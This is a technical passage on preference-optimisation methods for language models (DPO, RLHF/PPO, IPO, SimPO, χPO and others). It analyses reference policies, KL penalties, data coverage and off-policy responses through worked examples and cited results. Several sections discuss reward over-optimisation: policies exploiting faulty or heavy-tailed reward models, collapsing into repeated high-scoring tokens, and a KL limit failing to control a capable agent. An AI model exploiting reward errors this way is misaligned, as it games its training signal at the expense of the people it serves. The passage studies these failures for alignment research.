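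| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.602 |
| 0.02 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At β = 1, the wrong reference policy removes almost all the benefit that training achieves with the intended one. At β = 0.1, it lowers the expected reward by only about 0.0001. The wrong reference policy makes the best response one third as likely as the second, so the log-odds of the best response against the second are −1.1. The reward gap of 1 adds 1/β to these log-odds, which is 1 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 0.1.

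IPO follows the same pattern but needs a smaller KL weight because it works with win rates. The three responses win 70%, 50% and 30% of their comparisons, so neighbouring responses differ by only 0.2. IPO at τ = 0.1 therefore behaves much like DPO at β = 0.5. At τ = 1, the wrong reference policy lowers IPO's total preference from 0.53 to 0.42, so people prefer the original sampling policy's response more often than not.

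In this test, the three methods respond the same way to a wrong reference policy, although the published table has a tick for PPO and a cross for the other two.

### What is left of the difference

The gap between the two bounds comes largely from the method of proof. DPO's trained policy π̂ is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward r̂, so the argument for PPO applies to it as well. For a given prompt, with J for expected reward, π\* for the best policy and π̂_ref for the supplied anchor,

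$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+2\max_y\big|\hat r(y)-r^*(y)\big|.$$

This inequality doesn't divide the reward error by β. Substituting the error estimate from the DPO proof, √(v/n) + β e_ref, gives a bound of order

$$\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+\beta\,e_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

The error from a wrong reference policy now disappears as β shrinks, under the same assumptions Xu and colleagues make for DPO. Their DPO bound is valid, but its constant e_ref term doesn't show that DPO is less robust than PPO to a wrong reference policy.

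With a restricted policy class, two-stage RLHF and DPO give different results at larger values of β. Suppose the policy can only produce probabilities proportional to e^θ, 1 and e^(−θ). This class contains the ideal policy for the intended anchor but not for the wrong one. At β = 1, two-stage RLHF with the wrong anchor reaches an expected reward of 0.065. DPO reaches 0.072 if all pairs are equally common, −0.07 if nearly all comparisons are between the first two responses, and 0.20 if nearly all are between the last two. The wrong anchor makes DPO sensitive to which pairs are in the data, which can help or hurt. At β = 0.1, all four values are above 0.999.

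Lowering β reduces the influence of a wrong reference policy, but it also amplifies the noise in rewards estimated from limited data. Suppose two responses differ by 0.1 in true reward and the dataset contains 100 comparisons between them. The estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.2, so it has the wrong sign about 31% of the time. An error of 0.2 in this estimate shifts the policy's log-odds by 0.2 at β = 1 but by 2 at β = 0.1, which is enough to turn an even choice into odds of about seven to one.

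This problem isn't unique to DPO, although the bounds can give that impression. In the PPO bound, √(v/n) comes from the finite sample of prompts, and the noise in the human comparisons is part of e_r. In the DPO bound, √(v/n) comes from the comparisons, so we can't use the two terms to tell which method uses human judgements better. If both methods fit the same reward with the same anchor, they have the same noise problem.

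The KL-regularised value depends on β in the same way. With the KL term measured from the intended reference policy, the value falls from 0.309 to 0.057 at β = 1, but by less than 0.00001 at β = 0.1. Whether a method passes therefore depends much more on β than on whether it trains a separate reward model.

These results concern the reference policy in the KL penalty, not the source of the compared responses. In the bound for doubly robust preference optimisation, the error in the reference policy is multiplied by the error in the reward.

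### The anchor as a safeguard against a wrong reward

The advice to lower β depends on the reward being accurate. To illustrate, we can add a fourth response with a true reward of −5. The intended anchor gives it a probability of 0.0001 and splits the rest equally among the other three. A faulty reward model scores the fourth response at +5. The table gives the true expected reward after exact optimisation.

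| Reward model | Anchor's probability for the fourth response | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0001 | 0.575 | 0.851 | 1.000 |
| Correct | 0.01 | 0.575 | 0.851 | 1.000 |
| Faulty | 0.0001 | 0.515 | −1.704 | −5.000 |
| Faulty | 0.01 | −2.346 | −4.926 | −5.000 |

A reference policy that makes the bad response 100 times too likely does no visible harm when the reward model is correct. When the reward model is faulty and β = 1, the same error raises the response's probability after training from 1% to 52%. Reducing β, which corrected for the wrong reference policy earlier, makes this failure worse. PPO's tick for a wrong reference policy therefore applies to the first two rows but not the last two. DPO has the same weakness if its implicit reward overrates a rare response.

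Raheja and Pochhi describe the usual pattern of over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising as the policy moves away from the anchor, while the true reward peaks and then declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model as a substitute for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against them. For reinforcement learning, the true reward approximately followed d(a − b log d), which peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the reward model. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the true reward at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping training early.

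Xu and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a policy with PPO on the Helpful and Harmless dataset. If the reward model overfitted or became overconfident, the KL penalty stopped working and the policy collapsed into repeating high-scoring tokens. Overconfidence exaggerates reward gaps, which has the same effect as lowering β. Xu and colleagues trained the reward model for up to three epochs but used the version from the first, which had an evaluation accuracy of 72.1%.

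A good reference policy doesn't protect against every error in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the protection can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose that for any large score R, the reference policy gives a response with that score with probability 1/R². A policy can give this response with probability 1/√R and otherwise copy the reference policy. This raises its average score by about √R, while its KL divergence from the reference policy approaches zero as R grows.

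Raising R from 10,000 to 1,000,000 increases the gain in average score from 100 to 1,000, while the KL divergence falls from 0.13 to 0.02. The score can therefore grow without limit as the penalty approaches zero. If the high scores are mistakes, people gain nothing, because the policy still matches the anchor almost all the time. Normally distributed errors don't allow this, because the probability of a high score falls so fast that the penalty outweighs the gain. Kwa and co-workers measured existing reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed errors, which are safer.

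The reference policy may also be an imperfect imitation of the behaviour the developer trusts. If people would never give a particular harmful response, a KL penalty measured from their behaviour would be infinite for any policy that gives it. But a language model trained to imitate them may assign that response a probability of 0.0001. The penalty for always giving it is then only 9.2β, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

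In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter and co-workers prove that a KL limit measured from a Bayesian imitator of a trusted policy may fail to control a capable reinforcement learning agent, because the imitator must assign some probability to behaviour it hasn't ruled out, especially in unfamiliar situations. They acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure. It differs from choosing the wrong checkpoint because the imitator is working as it was trained to.

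### Anchors that prefer the rejected response

An anchor can conflict directly with the preference data. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}+\frac{r^*(y_w)-r^*(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, the optimal policy does too. This happens in the three-response example at β = 1, where the optimal policy gives the best response with probability 0.34 and the second best with probability 0.38. The order is correct when β is below 0.91.

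Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent in such cases. They reason that DPO's loss on a record always falls as the chosen response becomes more likely, so DPO has no finite optimum, whereas RLHF's optimum is finite and may favour the rejected response. But this reasoning applies to a pair whose labels are unanimous. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and contain both outcomes, DPO's loss has a finite minimum, which is the RLHF optimum given by the formula above. In an appendix, they acknowledge that DPO's algebra holds whichever response the optimal policy prefers. The conflict therefore comes from the KL-regularised objective that both methods share, and unanimous labels are a separate problem.

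Yang and colleagues estimate that, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would prefer the rejected response in 45.5% of pairs. This estimate depends on the scale of the reward. The reward gap divided by β averaged 0.20, so the average gap was 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size means people choose the better response only 50.5% of the time, so the scores are probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale.

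However, correcting the scale might not remove most of the conflicts. The anchor's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7. If they were normally distributed, roughly 37% of pairs would still be in conflict even with a reward gap of 1 for every pair. Much of the spread in log-ratios may come from length, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and longer responses usually have lower totals. An anchor can therefore assign a higher log-probability to a rejected response merely because it is shorter.

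In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a problem in DPO training that arises when the reference policy favours the rejected response, which they call premature satisfaction. Suppose β = 1, the reference policy's log-ratio of chosen to rejected response is −3, and the trained policy's has reached −1. The trained policy still favours the rejected response, but DPO's loss gives the pair a weight of only 0.12 because the log-ratio is already 2 higher than the reference's. Without the reference term, the weight would be 0.73.

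Whether this is premature depends on the developer's goal. If people prefer the chosen response 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1 and the optimal log-ratio is −2. The policy at −1 has already passed the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, and records with the opposite label would push it back. The weight is too small only if the developer wants the policy to favour the chosen response regardless of the reference policy.

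The effect's size also depends on β. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their controlled comparison, and at that value the weight in the example is 0.495 instead of 0.12. Their remedy, HyPO, replaces the reference policy's log-ratio with zero whenever it is negative. A conflicting pair with a log-ratio of −50 then starts with a weight of 0.62 instead of the 0.50 it has under DPO. This change alone raised the share of evaluation pairs in which the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability from 55.9% under DPO to 60.4%. HyPO's answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's.

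Whether HyPO ignores the anchor depends on the recorded label, so the same pair can have two different anchors if people label it differently. In the example with a 73% preference and an anchor log-ratio of −3, the solution at β = 1 is about 0.58 for HyPO, −2 for DPO and 1 for a loss with no anchor. Yuan and colleagues warn that HyPO may amplify label noise, because the anchor is sometimes right when it conflicts with the label.

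Yang and colleagues tested worse reference policies by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the preference data, then training on the remaining comparisons. Their method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a margin by which the chosen response must improve. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length.

| Data used to worsen the anchor | Pairs in conflict | DPO | CPO |
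|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23% | 27.60% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48% | 27.35% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98% | 24.34% |

CPO was clearly better with each damaged anchor. The evidence that DPO deteriorates as the anchor gets worse is weaker, since DPO did slightly better at 40% than at 30%. The policy also started from the damaged model, and greater damage left fewer comparisons for training, so the experiment mixes the effects of a bad anchor, a bad starting point and less data. It has no PPO run, so it provides no evidence that PPO tolerates these anchors better.

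CPO's margin formula also needs caution, because it multiplies a constant by the sum of 1/π_ref for the two responses. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of about 0.37, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁴³, so a margin calculated from the formula would overwhelm the rest of the loss. A later result in the paper replaces the sum with 2, which makes the margin a constant. The experiments support adding a margin, but not this particular formula.

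*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) addresses the same kind of conflict by penalising a third response, which the anchor generates by always choosing its most probable next token. The penalty applies only while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

### Changing, updating or dropping the anchor

A better reference policy can improve results considerably. In the full version of HyPO, Yuan and colleagues used a reference policy already trained on preferences by another method. Replacing it with the default reference lowered the length-controlled win rate from 34.7% to 29.3% for a Llama-3-8B base model and from 49.5% to 45.3% for an instruction-tuned one. But better references can still conflict with the preference data, and one trained with SimPO, a method described below, favoured the rejected response in about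 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO corrects for length and this measurement didn't, so length may explain part of the 45%. Yuan and colleagues also cite Liu, Liu and Cohan, who found DPO sensitive to both the choice and the strength of its reference policy.

Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) updates the reference policy during training to follow the policy being trained. An idealised version shows why this can help. If each round solves the DPO problem completely and the result becomes the next reference policy, k rounds give the same policy as one round with β/k, which is a weaker KL penalty. In the three-response example, starting from the wrong reference policy at β = 1 gives an expected reward of 0.064 after one round, 0.587 after two and 0.980 after five.

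Updating the reference policy therefore weakens the influence of a wrong initial one, but also any protection it offered. With the faulty reward model from the four-response example, two rounds at β = 1 lower the true reward from 0.515 to −1.704. Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that updating the reference policy reduces over-optimisation in practice. This doesn't follow from the idealised calculation, perhaps because real training makes small, partial updates and stops early.

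Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses no reference policy. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by a fixed margin. Without the length correction and the margin, its loss would be equivalent to DPO's with a uniform reference policy, which gives every response equal probability. The intended reference policy in the three-response example is uniform, so this simplified loss would reach 0.575 there at β = 1. For a language model, however, a uniform distribution over all strings of text would put almost all its probability on nonsense. In practice, SimPO avoids producing nonsense because it starts from a competent model and trains it briefly on sensible responses.

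The reference policy's effect on the loss depends on the preference pairs. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compared the reference policy's log-ratios for UltraFeedback's original responses with those for responses that the same model had regenerated. The regenerated pairs' log-ratios varied less and averaged closer to zero. The paper cites this as a reason to drop the reference policy. If every log-ratio were zero, DPO's loss would be identical to the reference-free loss. An average near zero is weaker evidence, because large positive and negative log-ratios can cancel.

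Yuan and colleagues compared these options on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Method | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B instruct | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed anchor | 22.6% | 35.1% | 24.3% | 40.9% |
| TR-DPO, updated anchor | 24.9% | 36.5% | 31.8% | 46.7% |
| SimPO, no anchor | 27.3% | 38.4% | 30.7% | 46.0% |
| HyPO, full version | 32.8% | 38.9% | 34.7% | 49.5% |

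Every alternative beat DPO on all four models. TR-DPO gained between 1.4 and 7.5 points, and SimPO between 3.3 and 6.4. SimPO did better than TR-DPO on the Mistral models and slightly worse on the Llama models, so the results don't show that dropping the reference policy is better than updating it. SimPO's gains may also come from its length correction or its margin.

Part of HyPO's lead over DPO comes from a better reference policy and an added margin. In an ablation on the two Llama models, full HyPO beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points, and removing both additions reduced that lead by 4.2 points. The remaining 4.7 points, roughly half of the improvement, therefore come from ignoring the reference policy on conflicting pairs.

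## When the compared responses came from another policy

Many preference datasets contain responses from models that the developer isn't training. Under ideal conditions this does no harm, because DPO and two-stage RLHF reach the same policy whichever model wrote the responses. In practice at least one of those conditions usually fails. The most important here is coverage, meaning that the data include the kinds of response the trained policy would give.

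### When the source makes no difference

For one prompt, DPO's average loss is a weighted sum over pairs of responses,

$$\mathcal L(\pi)=\sum_{y,y'}\mu(y)\,\mu(y')\,\ell_\pi(y,y'),$$

where μ is the sampling policy and ℓ_π(y, y′) is the average loss on that pair. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, each pair's loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap equals the true reward gap. The policy proportional to π_ref exp(r\*/β) achieves this for every pair at once. The weights then have no effect on the solution, as long as none of them is zero. A developer who takes 80% of the responses from a weak model ends up with the same policy as one who samples all responses equally, and neither needs to know μ.

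The cross for DPO under "reference policy" in the published table therefore doesn't apply to a developer who is only wrong about which policy produced the responses. That mistake affects DPO only if the developer uses the supposed source as the anchor, which is the error the previous section examined.

The argument depends on the Bradley–Terry model, a policy class that contains the ideal policy, unlimited data and a source that gives every response nonzero probability. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong or the policy class lacks the ideal policy, a different μ can change which response ranks first, as in the earlier examples.

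Limited data make rare responses risky even when the other conditions hold. With 10,000 comparisons of closely matched responses and β = 0.1, a typical error in the estimated reward changes a response's odds by a factor of almost 90 if its probability under μ is 0.001, but by a factor of only 1.6 if its probability is 0.1.

### Responses that nobody compared

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three responses. The anchor gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. If a and b are the trained policy's probabilities for these two, the DPO loss is

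$$\log\!\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big),$$

which reaches its minimum whenever b is zero. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore fits the data perfectly, although it usually gives a response that nobody compared. PPO can't produce this policy, because the KL penalty for the third response would be infinite.

The example depends on the anchor giving the third response a probability of exactly zero, which a language model never does. With a probability of 0.001 instead, PPO at β = 0.1 reaches the same 0.9 if the reward model scores the third response just 0.84 higher than the first. That could happen because the reward model has no data on the third response. The example also uses a unanimous label, which no finite reward gap can match.

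*The Importance of Online Data* removes the second weakness. It assumes bounded rewards and lets the implicit rewards be nearly correct on the responses in the data. Suppose the two covered responses would have all the probability if their implicit rewards were correct, but both rewards are 0.01 too low. The third response then gets 9.5% of the probability at β = 0.1 and 63% at β = 0.01. The comparisons can't reveal the error because the gap between the first two rewards is still correct.

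The paper gives such a policy a value of minus infinity, because its KL divergence from the anchor is infinite. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving 9.5% of the probability to the third response lowers expected reward by at most 0.095.

### Global and local coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* compares two coverage conditions, assuming that one policy π_ref is both the source and the anchor. Global coverage requires a constant C_glo such that, for every policy π, every prompt and every response,

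$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}.$$

The definition of C_glo covers every policy, including one that always gives the anchor's least likely response, so C_glo is at least the number of responses the model can write.

Local coverage requires the same inequality only for policies whose KL divergence from the anchor is below some limit, so its constant C_loc can be much smaller. If ε is the average squared error of the fitted reward on responses from the source, the shortfalls in KL-regularised value are at most of order

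$$\text{DPO: } C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad\qquad \text{two-stage RLHF: } C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

The RLHF bound holds because the second stage directly limits the policy's KL divergence from the anchor. The trained policy scores at least as well on the fitted objective as the anchor, whose KL penalty is zero. If the fitted rewards lie between −R and R, the policy's average reward can exceed the anchor's by at most 2R, so its KL divergence is at most 2R/β. DPO has no such limit because its loss involves only the responses in the dataset.

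The advantage can still be small, because a limited KL divergence allows very large changes in the probabilities of rare responses. With R = 1 and β = 1, the KL limit is 2. A policy can satisfy this limit while giving a probability of 0.1 to a response that the anchor produces once in ten billion samples. The exact optimum, however, makes no response more than e^(2R/β) times as likely as the anchor does. That factor is 7.4 at β = 1, but about 485 million at β = 0.1.

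RLHF also loses its guarantee if the reward model can give unseen responses unlimited scores. *The Importance of Online Data* notes this and assumes bounded rewards, which developers can enforce by clipping. It also shows that DPO would have the local guarantee if a developer could discard every policy with a KL divergence above 2R/β. In this theory, the methods differ in their control over the responses the policy itself generates, and a separate reward model doesn't provide that control by itself.

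The paper tests this idea with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which is unrelated to the method of the same abbreviation by Yuan and colleagues. The hybrid method keeps the DPO loss on the old comparisons and adds a KL penalty on new responses from the current policy, which don't need labels. The table shows results on the TL;DR summarisation data, with GPT-4 as the judge and three seeds per method.

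| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | Hybrid | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Hybrid | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The hybrid method used no extra human judgements, so the gain came from the penalty. It still did worse than PPO did in an earlier study with a similar set-up, which suggests that poor control of the KL divergence explains only part of DPO's disadvantage.

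### Generalising to unseen responses

These bounds treat the quality of an unseen response as unknown, but a network may generalise to it from similar responses. Suppose three responses have true rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the policy class forces their implicit rewards to lie on a straight line. Comparisons of the first two alone then determine all three. Starting from a uniform anchor with β = 1, DPO ends at probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both compared responses become less likely, while the probability of the best response doubles even though it appeared in no comparison.

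*The Importance of Online Data* offers this as an explanation for why DPO often lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected responses. In its simulation, 100 responses share 16 features, and the comparisons cover only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50.

The same mechanism does harm when the pattern in the data doesn't continue. If the third response's true reward is −1 instead of 2, the comparisons are the same and DPO produces the same policy, but the average reward falls from 0 to −0.42. Two-stage RLHF would give the same result if its reward model were restricted to the same straight line. In a second simulation, without shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses even though it had no information about their quality.

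### Reward models trained on old responses

Two-stage RLHF fits its reward model to responses from one policy, then uses it to score responses from a policy that keeps changing. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this can lead to the wrong policy even with unlimited data, because the reward model that best fits the original responses may not best fit the current policy's responses.

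The problem arises when the reward class doesn't contain the true reward. The fit then gives little weight to pairs that were rare in the original data, even if the new policy produces them often. If the class does contain the true reward, one reward function fits every pair, and the source of the responses again makes no difference.

The correction gives each old comparison the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w|x)\;\pi(y_l|x)}{\mu(y_w|x)\;\mu(y_l|x)},$$

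where π is the current policy. If π makes the chosen response three times as likely as the source did and the rejected one twice as likely, the comparison counts six times. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on comparisons drawn from π, so the developer can refit the reward model without new labels. In the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues, weights that made all pairs count equally would turn a fit that ranks the best response last into one that ranks it first.

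The weights can become very large for long texts. If the current policy makes each token of two 100-token responses 5% more likely, the weight is about 17,000. The error bound of Ackermann and colleagues grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a few such records make it useless. In their language-model experiments they therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 17,000 into 1.01 and removes almost all of the correction.

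Their full method also moves the anchor of the KL penalty to the latest policy each time it refits the reward model. On TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, it raised the win rate over reference summaries from 62.9% for PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. A large reward model stood in for human judges. A single-seed ablation separates the changes:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
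| PPO with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the anchor moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two reward models | 68.6% |
| Full method, three reward models | 71.7% |

Moving the anchor accounts for most of the gain. Changing the power from 0.001 to 0.003 lowered the win rate from 74.3% to 70.0%, and raising it to 0.01 brought it back to 74.3%, so differences of a few points may be noise. There is good evidence that the complete procedure works, but only weak evidence that its reweighting helps. Reweighting did clearly help in a two-dimensional toy problem that used the full weights, where three rounds came close to the best policy.

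### A penalty that matches the uncertainty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is the wrong measure of how far a policy can safely move from the data. Let e(y) be the error of the fitted reward for response y. The average error on the trained policy's responses satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}|e|\Big]\le\sqrt{C^\pi\;\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]},\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big].$$

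The coefficient C^π measures how poorly the data cover the policy π. The policy above that gives a one-in-ten-billion response a probability of 0.1 has a KL divergence of only about 2, but its C^π is about 100 million, so a penalty on C^π would rule it out. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, C^π is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence from π_ref.

Their method, χPO, adds this penalty to DPO by changing the implicit reward from β log z to β(z + log z), where z is π/π_ref. It also clips the reward gaps. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the new penalty makes no response more than 1 + R/β times as likely as π_ref does. Under the KL penalty, the limit is e^(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

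For n comparisons and a suitable β, the expected reward of χPO's policy falls short of that of any comparison policy π by at most a term of order √(C^π/n). The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The guarantee requires the data to cover only π (single-policy coverage), whereas the corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy in the class.

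Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. The anchor gives a safe response a probability of 0.5, two rare responses 0.0005 each and a useless one 0.499. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has 1 and the other has 0, but the developer doesn't know which rare response is better. In about 13% of datasets of 1,000 comparisons, neither rare response appears, and the fitted reward may favour the wrong one. The table gives the true expected reward when that happens.

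| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Always giving the safe response would earn 0.5. At β = 0.05, DPO gives the bad rare response 96% of the time, while χPO gives it 0.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues say no β gives DPO a good trade-off in this example, but the calculation is less unfavourable to DPO, since β = 0.15 brings it within 0.03 of the safe response's 0.5. They refer to a more complex construction in which DPO fails for every β.

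χPO's protection also requires the anchor to be the source of the data. If another model wrote the responses, an answer can be common under the anchor but absent from the comparisons. The ratio π/π_ref then stays small, and the penalty doesn't register that the answer's reward is a guess.

### Covering the opponents

Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences don't follow a reward, single-policy coverage isn't enough for methods that seek a Nash policy. For example, if people split evenly between A and B, and the dataset contains no comparisons with a third response, D, then the data can't distinguish between two populations. In one, everybody prefers D to A and people split evenly between D and B, so the Nash policy is to answer B. In the other, A and B swap roles, so the Nash policy is to answer A.

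The data are the same in both cases and cover the Nash policy well, but the developer can't tell which policy that is. Answering A and B equally often is the safest policy, but D still beats it 75% of the time. A developer who wants an unbeaten policy needs data on its possible opponents as well as on the policy itself. Huang and colleagues give a self-play version of χPO that works under a condition stronger than single-policy coverage but much weaker than coverage of every policy.

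In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) claim that single-policy coverage does suffice for general preferences. Their result probably differs because they penalise both players for moving away from the anchor. If the anchor gives D a probability of one in a million and β is 0.1, an opponent that always answers D incurs a penalty of 1.4 to raise its winning probability by 0.25. The penalty makes D irrelevant, so the developer doesn't need to know how good it is.

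### Choosing what to compare next

The simplest way to choose new responses for people to compare is to sample them from the current policy. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, point out that this reveals nothing about good responses that the policy almost never gives. For the Bradley–Terry case, they describe a remedy called XPO, which adds a term to the DPO loss to lower the probability of responses sampled from the anchor. This moves the policy towards responses that people have seldom judged.

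For Nash objectives, they study INPO, which repeatedly compares the policy's own responses and updates it with a squared loss. They construct a game in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, INPO stays a constant distance from the Nash policy through round T whenever

$$4n(T+1)\le\delta\,e^{1/(4\beta)},$$

where n is the number of samples per round. For δ = 0.1, the result rules out success with fewer than about 6,700 samples at β = 0.02 and about 1.8 billion at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1 it rules out nothing. The obstacle is therefore specific to weak penalties, and a typical task may be easier than the constructed one.

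Their alternative, ENPO, trains a separate explorer policy to find opponents that the data give little information about, then collects comparisons against them. It also adds a term that keeps the main policy close to its own recent responses, so that exploration doesn't destabilise training. The number of samples it needs no longer grows exponentially in 1/β. Nan and colleagues report that a practical version outperformed their baselines when training Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

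The title of *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* seems to contradict this need for exploration. In each round, the paper's algorithm compares a response from the current best policy with one from the anchor, refits the preference model and adopts the optimal policy for the new fit. It gives no bonus to uncertain responses. Wu, Yang and colleagues prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T, for both Bradley–Terry and general preferences. Their earlier benchmark for general preferences was √T.

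The bound for general preferences also contains the factor e^(1/β). With rewards or preference probabilities between 0 and 1, the KL penalty keeps every candidate policy's probabilities within that factor of the anchor's, so samples from the anchor eventually cover everything the best policy might do. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. Even with all other constants set to 1, the bound stays above a loss of 1 per round until about 280,000 rounds. So greedy sampling is efficient in the number of rounds but not in 1/β, which is consistent with the lower bound for INPO.

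### Experiments with a model's own responses

According to *The Importance of Online Data*, Tang and co-workers found in 2024 that online methods repeatedly outperformed offline ones. They tested several explanations and concluded that sampling from the current policy was necessary.

Xu, Fu and colleagues tested the same idea in 2024 on SafeRLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and safety judgements. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the unrelated Alpaca instructions. For iterative DPO, the model generated new responses and a learned reward model labelled them. The helpfulness scores are relative to an existing model, Beaver.

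| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO on the dataset's responses | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Training on the model's own responses made DPO as safe as PPO, though much less helpful. The source of the responses wasn't DPO's only problem, since removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe raised the safety rate to 95.8% without any new responses.

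Results on programming tasks also count against a simple coverage explanation. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of the CodeContest problems after supervised fine-tuning. DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset reduced this to zero. Iterative DPO, which used the model's own programs, reached 3.2%, still below the supervised model, while PPO reached 22.4%. PPO needed careful tuning, however. On the easiest APPS problems, a basic PPO run lowered the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, and larger batches and other changes raised it to 44.4%.

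In more recent experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the supervised model being trained wrote the compared responses, which separates the effect of online training from the effect of using another policy's data. Across six combinations of model and task, the online method beat DPO in three and lost in three. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR, PPO won 62.9% of comparisons with the reference summaries and DPO 43.7%. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, PPO won 47.3% and DPO 64.8%. DPO also did better when the researchers reduced the number of comparisons. Most of these results come from a single seed, but they don't support the view that online training always wins.

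### Estimating an unknown source

When the model behind a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the anchor on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch by making the dataset's responses more likely under the anchor. The SafeRLHF results support a version of this practice. Fine-tuning on safe responses before running DPO raised its safety rate by 16 points and made its answers more helpful. PPO's helpfulness score also rose, from 1.69 to 4.47. The fine-tuned model was both the anchor and the starting point for training, so the experiment doesn't show which of these two changes helped.

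An anchor fitted to preferred responses is a biased estimate of the source policy μ, because preferred responses follow the distribution 2μ(y)w(y), where w(y) is the rate at which y wins against responses from μ. If the three summaries in the first section are sampled equally, they make up 0.44, 0.33 and 0.23 of the preferred responses. DPO then applies the preferences a second time. At β = 1, it gives the best summary a probability of 0.66 with this anchor, compared with 0.57 with the true source as the anchor. Keeping the true source and lowering β to 0.7 would have roughly the same effect.

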